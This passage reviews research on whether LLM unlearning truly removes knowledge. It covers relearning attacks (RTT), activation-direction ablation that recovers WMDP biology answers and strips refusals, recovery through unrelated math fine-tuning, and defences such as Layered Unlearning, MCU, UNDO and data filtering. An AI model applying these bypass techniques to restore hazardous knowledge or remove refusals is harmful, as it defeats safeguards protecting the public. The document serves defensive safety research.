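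Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a difference. A developer could in principle remove what a model learned in fine-tuning, and lose nothing else, by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version to restore, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, forgetting it always means losing some other knowledge.

Their experiment supports the fine-tuning explanation but does not prove it. It measures how quickly models stop showing knowledge, not whether retraining would bring it back. As in Random Birthdays, the subjects taught by fine-tuning were also the invented ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of using invented subjects.

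Roger expects that even unrelated further training might be enough to erase the birthdays, although some evidence suggests that fine-tuned facts can be durable. In experiments with other models, teaching a model to talk like a pirate often removed bad behaviour that researchers had trained into it. But when they fine-tuned a Llama model on MMLU test questions and then gave it the same pirate training, it lost very little of what it had learned.

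A cleaner experiment would scatter invented birthdays through the pretraining text and then try to unlearn them. If RTT recovered them, the likely reason would be how the model had learned them. This may be hard to do, since Roger notes that researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to plant invented facts in pretraining. For now, fine-tuning is the better-supported explanation, though repetition may also contribute.

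### What the correction means for other benchmarks

In many unlearning benchmarks, of which TOFU is the best known, researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. This makes it easy to build a control model that never learned the facts. But if fine-tuned facts are easier to remove than pretrained ones, a method can do well on such a benchmark and still fail on the pretrained knowledge that developers worry about.

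Deeb and Roger saw this happen with GD and RIA, which passed only on the birthdays. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, tests pretrained knowledge separately because it may not be as easy or hard to unlearn as fine-tuned knowledge. The problem is common in that field. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks that Chew and colleagues compared with their own relied on fine-tuned knowledge.

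When they announced the correction, Deeb and Roger warned that tests like TOFU might overestimate how reliable unlearning is. They said they could not tell how serious the problem was, because they had seen it in only one dataset. Failures on fine-tuned facts are still informative. These facts seem comparatively easy to remove, so if a method fails on them, as RMU did, there is little reason to trust it with harder ones.

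Deeb and Roger also recommend that researchers who develop unlearning methods state whether they want to remove information or only make it harder to access. Deeb and Roger accept that the second goal could be enough for safety, though it is harder to verify. They recommend that researchers who aim for removal test their methods with attacks that try to recover the information, such as RTT, and release their models and code so that others can run such attacks too. Deeb and Roger could check RMU and RepNoise on the inventors' own models only because the inventors had shared them.

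## Why forgotten facts return together, and whether newer methods prevent it

The facts in T and V are independent, so the content of T cannot explain why V returns. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) proposed that unlearning leaves the facts in place and adds a single inhibitor for all of them, a mechanism that becomes active on forget-set text and blocks the answers. On this hypothesis, retraining on T removes the inhibitor, so the answers in V return as well.

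They reproduced the effect in a very small model that learns to tell clusters of points on a plane from an evenly scattered background. The clusters belong to three groups, A, B and R. Unlearning trains the model to treat A and B as background while still recognizing R, and accuracy on A falls from 100% to 2%. Retraining on B alone raises accuracy on A to 93%.

The layout of the points may explain part of this. When Qian and colleagues gave each group its own region of the plane, much less came back. Neighbouring clusters depend on some of the same weights, but it is less clear what unrelated facts in a language model would have in common.

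RMU almost builds in a shared suppressor, because it pushes the activations for all forget-set text towards the same direction. A small study posted on an online forum in August 2026 tried cancelling that push in a version of Llama 3, using a technique from Arditi and Chughtai. It took the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set text, and removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 28.0% to 53.9% without any retraining. The original model scored 73.2%, so removing a single direction recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

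This suppressor may differ from the mechanism that causes ordinary refusals. The same study found a clean refusal direction in one of its six unlearned models, a variant of RMU. Removing that direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero but recovered none of the forgotten knowledge.

### Several suppressors instead of one

If a single inhibitor is the weak point, a developer could try to build several. Layered Unlearning, the method Qian and colleagues designed for this, divides the forget set into parts called folds and unlearns them in stages. With three folds, it works as follows:

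1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B, C and the retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B while keeping C and the retain set.
3. Unlearn A, B and C while keeping the retain set.

At the first stage, the model has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so it needs an inhibitor specific to A. The second stage should add an inhibitor that covers A and B, and the third stage should add one that covers A, B and C. Retraining on C then removes only the last inhibitor, so A and B stay suppressed, while retraining on A removes all three inhibitors.

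The small model behaved mostly as predicted. With two folds, retraining on B restored A to only 30%, compared with 93% after ordinary unlearning, but retraining on A still restored B to 96%.

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr and tested it with a form of RTT, fine-tuning the model on some folds and measuring its accuracy on the others. They used one fixed set of training settings for the attack, whereas Deeb and Roger had searched over learning rates. The table shows accuracy on WMDP after the attacker retrains on multiple-choice questions or on raw text about the same subjects.

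| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

Layering protects A from an attacker who has only C, but not C from an attacker who has A. A developer could put the most dangerous facts in the first fold, but would have to rely on attackers never obtaining any of them. More folds also make the training harder, because the model must learn to tell every pair of folds apart, and the number of pairs grows from three with three folds to 45 with ten.

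Raw text raised the layered model's score to 36%, from a 26% that looks like complete forgetting, so RTT with multiple-choice questions can understate what remains in a model. Some of the increase may be new learning, since raw text can teach a model things that unrelated questions cannot. Raw text is not always the stronger attack, so a careful tester would try both. It made little difference against SimNPO, a method related to gradient ascent, and Deeb and Roger recovered the most with full multiple-choice questions.

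### Recovery from unrelated training

The form of the training examples may matter more than their subject. In their TOFU experiment, Yoon and colleagues compared retraining on other facts about the forgotten authors with retraining on questions that asked for different authors' names. Retraining on the name questions consistently recovered more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, it brought forgotten names back within a few updates, while retraining on other facts about the same authors recovered nothing.

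This fits RTT, where T and V consist of the same kind of question. Yoon and colleagues suggest rewording the forget set into many sentence structures before unlearning, which reduced recovery in their own relearning test, though that test differs from RTT. Rewording may not be enough for pretrained facts, since Deeb and Roger had already unlearned several rewordings of each fact and RTT still recovered the facts.

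Fine-tuning data does not always need a similar form to bring forgotten facts back. The August 2026 forum study fine-tuned its six unlearned models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The RMU model's accuracy on the forgotten biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original 73.2%. Its MMLU score fell by about three points, so a general improvement at tests does not explain the rise. The result is also hard to explain by the kind of leakage Feng and colleagues described, because mathematics problems do not teach biology.

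The other models recovered less. The GD model rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but this result is hard to interpret because its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had badly damaged that model, and the mathematics training may have repaired its general ability to answer questions.

A restored score can also overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. The study's author read the models' written answers to questions whose answers changed when the activation direction was removed, a different intervention from the mathematics training. Only 40% of the RMU model's recovered answers, and 47% of its variant's, came with reasoning that supported them. The rest contradicted themselves or named the right option without support. Much of this was general damage from unlearning, because even on questions that the RMU model had answered correctly throughout, only 63% of its answers had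 sound reasoning. The samples were small, and an even smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

WMDP also contains the kind of patterns that Feng and colleagues warned about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Every option in the Years dataset is a four-digit number, so its results are easier to interpret.

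### Unlearning that reaches further into the model

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* introduced the KUnBR method and used RTT as its main test. KUnBR is based on the idea that earlier methods change a few "cover layers", which mask what the other layers still store. Once the model stops giving the answers, the training objective is mostly met, so there is little to drive changes elsewhere.

KUnBR first applies ordinary GD to the whole model. It then estimates where the facts are by measuring how much small changes to each layer's weights affect the loss on the forget set. It groups neighbouring layers into blocks, takes a high-scoring block from the unlearned model, and inserts it into the original model, whose layers have not learned to mask anything. It trains only the inserted block with GD, returns it to the unlearned model, and repeats the process with the next block.

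This may not remove facts, because the fixed layers still hold whatever they held before and the block could lower accuracy by learning to mask it. Deeb and Roger deliberately built a model that hides birthdays in this way. The case for KUnBR therefore rests on its test results.

On Years, the original Llama 3 model scored 63.2%. RMU lowered the score to 24.2%, but RTT then raised it to 68.3%. KUnBR lowered the original score to 25.9%, and RTT then raised it only to 36.0%. On WMDP-Deduped, the score after RTT was 38.8% with KUnBR and 52.2% with the best of the five other methods. With Zephyr, KUnBR's score after RTT was lower on Years (28.5%) and higher on WMDP-Deduped (42.7%).

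These scores depend heavily on the settings. Across twelve combinations of the number of blocks and the share of them selected for retraining, accuracy on Years after RTT ranged from 15.2% to 50.0%. A developer would have to run RTT to find a good combination, then test it on new facts to check that it doesn't work only on the first ones.

The results for invented birthdays in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* conflict with Deeb and Roger's on whether GD and RIA can remove facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. Accuracy after RTT was 80.2% with GD and 73.8% with RIA, while Deeb and Roger's corrected recovery rates for the same methods were below 35%.

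Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, have a more geometric account of why facts return together. A model's activations differ from one text to the next, but most of the variation lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share. They found that unlearning mainly moves activations along these directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the movement. Changes along the minor directions last longer. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of a change that *n* steps of retraining undo is about

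$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 n}$$

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and *c* is a constant. If retraining has undone 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it has undone only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the remaining directions. It worked best with two existing techniques. One pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values. The other, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

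Xiao and colleagues also tested MCU against RTT, in combination with CIR and the first technique, and got one of the strongest results so far. Accuracy on Years was 68.4% in the original model, 25.9% after unlearning and 30.9% after RTT, while the MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 63.8%. With RMU alone, accuracy on Years returned to 64.3% after RTT. CIR contributed more than MCU did. Adding CIR to the first technique lowered accuracy after RTT from 51.5% to 39.4%, and adding MCU as well lowered it to 30.9%. Xiao and colleagues used a newer version of Llama than the KUnBR experiments, so the two methods' scores are not directly comparable.

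A score of 30.9% is about what a model scored when it had never been taught the birthdays. But the theory behind MCU predicts only that retraining will be slow to reverse its changes, not that the facts are gone. RepNoise also seemed to resist retraining until Deeb and Roger searched more widely for settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern for several well-known unlearning methods. The researchers fine-tuned the models on WMDP biology data, leaving out the test questions. Some methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the researchers tried enough rates. Those experiments came before MCU, which would need an equally thorough search.

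### Starting again with new weights

The standard for complete removal is a model that never learned the facts. Siddiqui and colleagues made such a model for comparison by retraining an image classifier from scratch without the pictures to be forgotten. The comparison is only useful for unusual pictures, because the retrained classifier can recognize typical aeroplanes without having seen those particular ones.

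Siddiqui and colleagues also measured how far each unlearning method moved the weights from their original values. The methods that moved them least were the easiest to reverse. Adding random noise to every weight and then training on the retain set made unlearning much harder to reverse, although the most resistant models were also the least accurate on ordinary test pictures.

In language models, distance is a less reliable guide to whether forgotten content will return. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that on TOFU, a model can resist relearning when an attacker retrains it only on retain-set data, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the attacker also uses forget-set data.

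Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still retain the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model picked it up much faster than the English-only model did. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

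Lee and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to copy another's predictions, to make unlearning more robust. They first suppressed the unwanted knowledge with a standard unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into a new one. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so knowledge that does not appear in those outputs has no obvious way to reach it.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so their method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

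$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage this causes. A larger α makes the knowledge harder to recover but requires more training.

In small models trained on languages or arithmetic, the strongest version of UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The results were weaker on Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, using text equal to 0.015% of the model's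 pretraining data. They tested UNDO by fine-tuning on forget-set data at several learning rates, not with RTT.

### Keeping the facts out of pretraining

Deeb and Roger considered filtering the pretraining data impractical, but O'Brien and colleagues have since shown that the filtering itself can take less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Their keyword search passes more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier checks only the rest.

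They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This test differs from RTT and is in one way harsher, because the attacker directly teaches the missing subject.

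Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text also did not increase their knowledge of the filtered subject. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on unwanted text. Both results would be expected if filtering had kept the knowledge out and circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from otherwise harmless documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model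 size.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as an RMU model, so RMU was far less resistant to relearning. This test compares unlearning with never having learned, although it was not RTT either.

Filtering depends on labelling the data correctly, so the model may still learn the knowledge if the developer misses some of the relevant text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to reduce this problem by directing what the model learns from labelled examples during pretraining into a set of weights that the developer can later remove. Unlabelled examples on the same subject then tend to change mostly those weights too.

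None of these approaches helps with an existing model, because the developer has to pretrain a new one. Filtered models can also use information they are given, and those of O'Brien and colleagues answered well when supplied with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.
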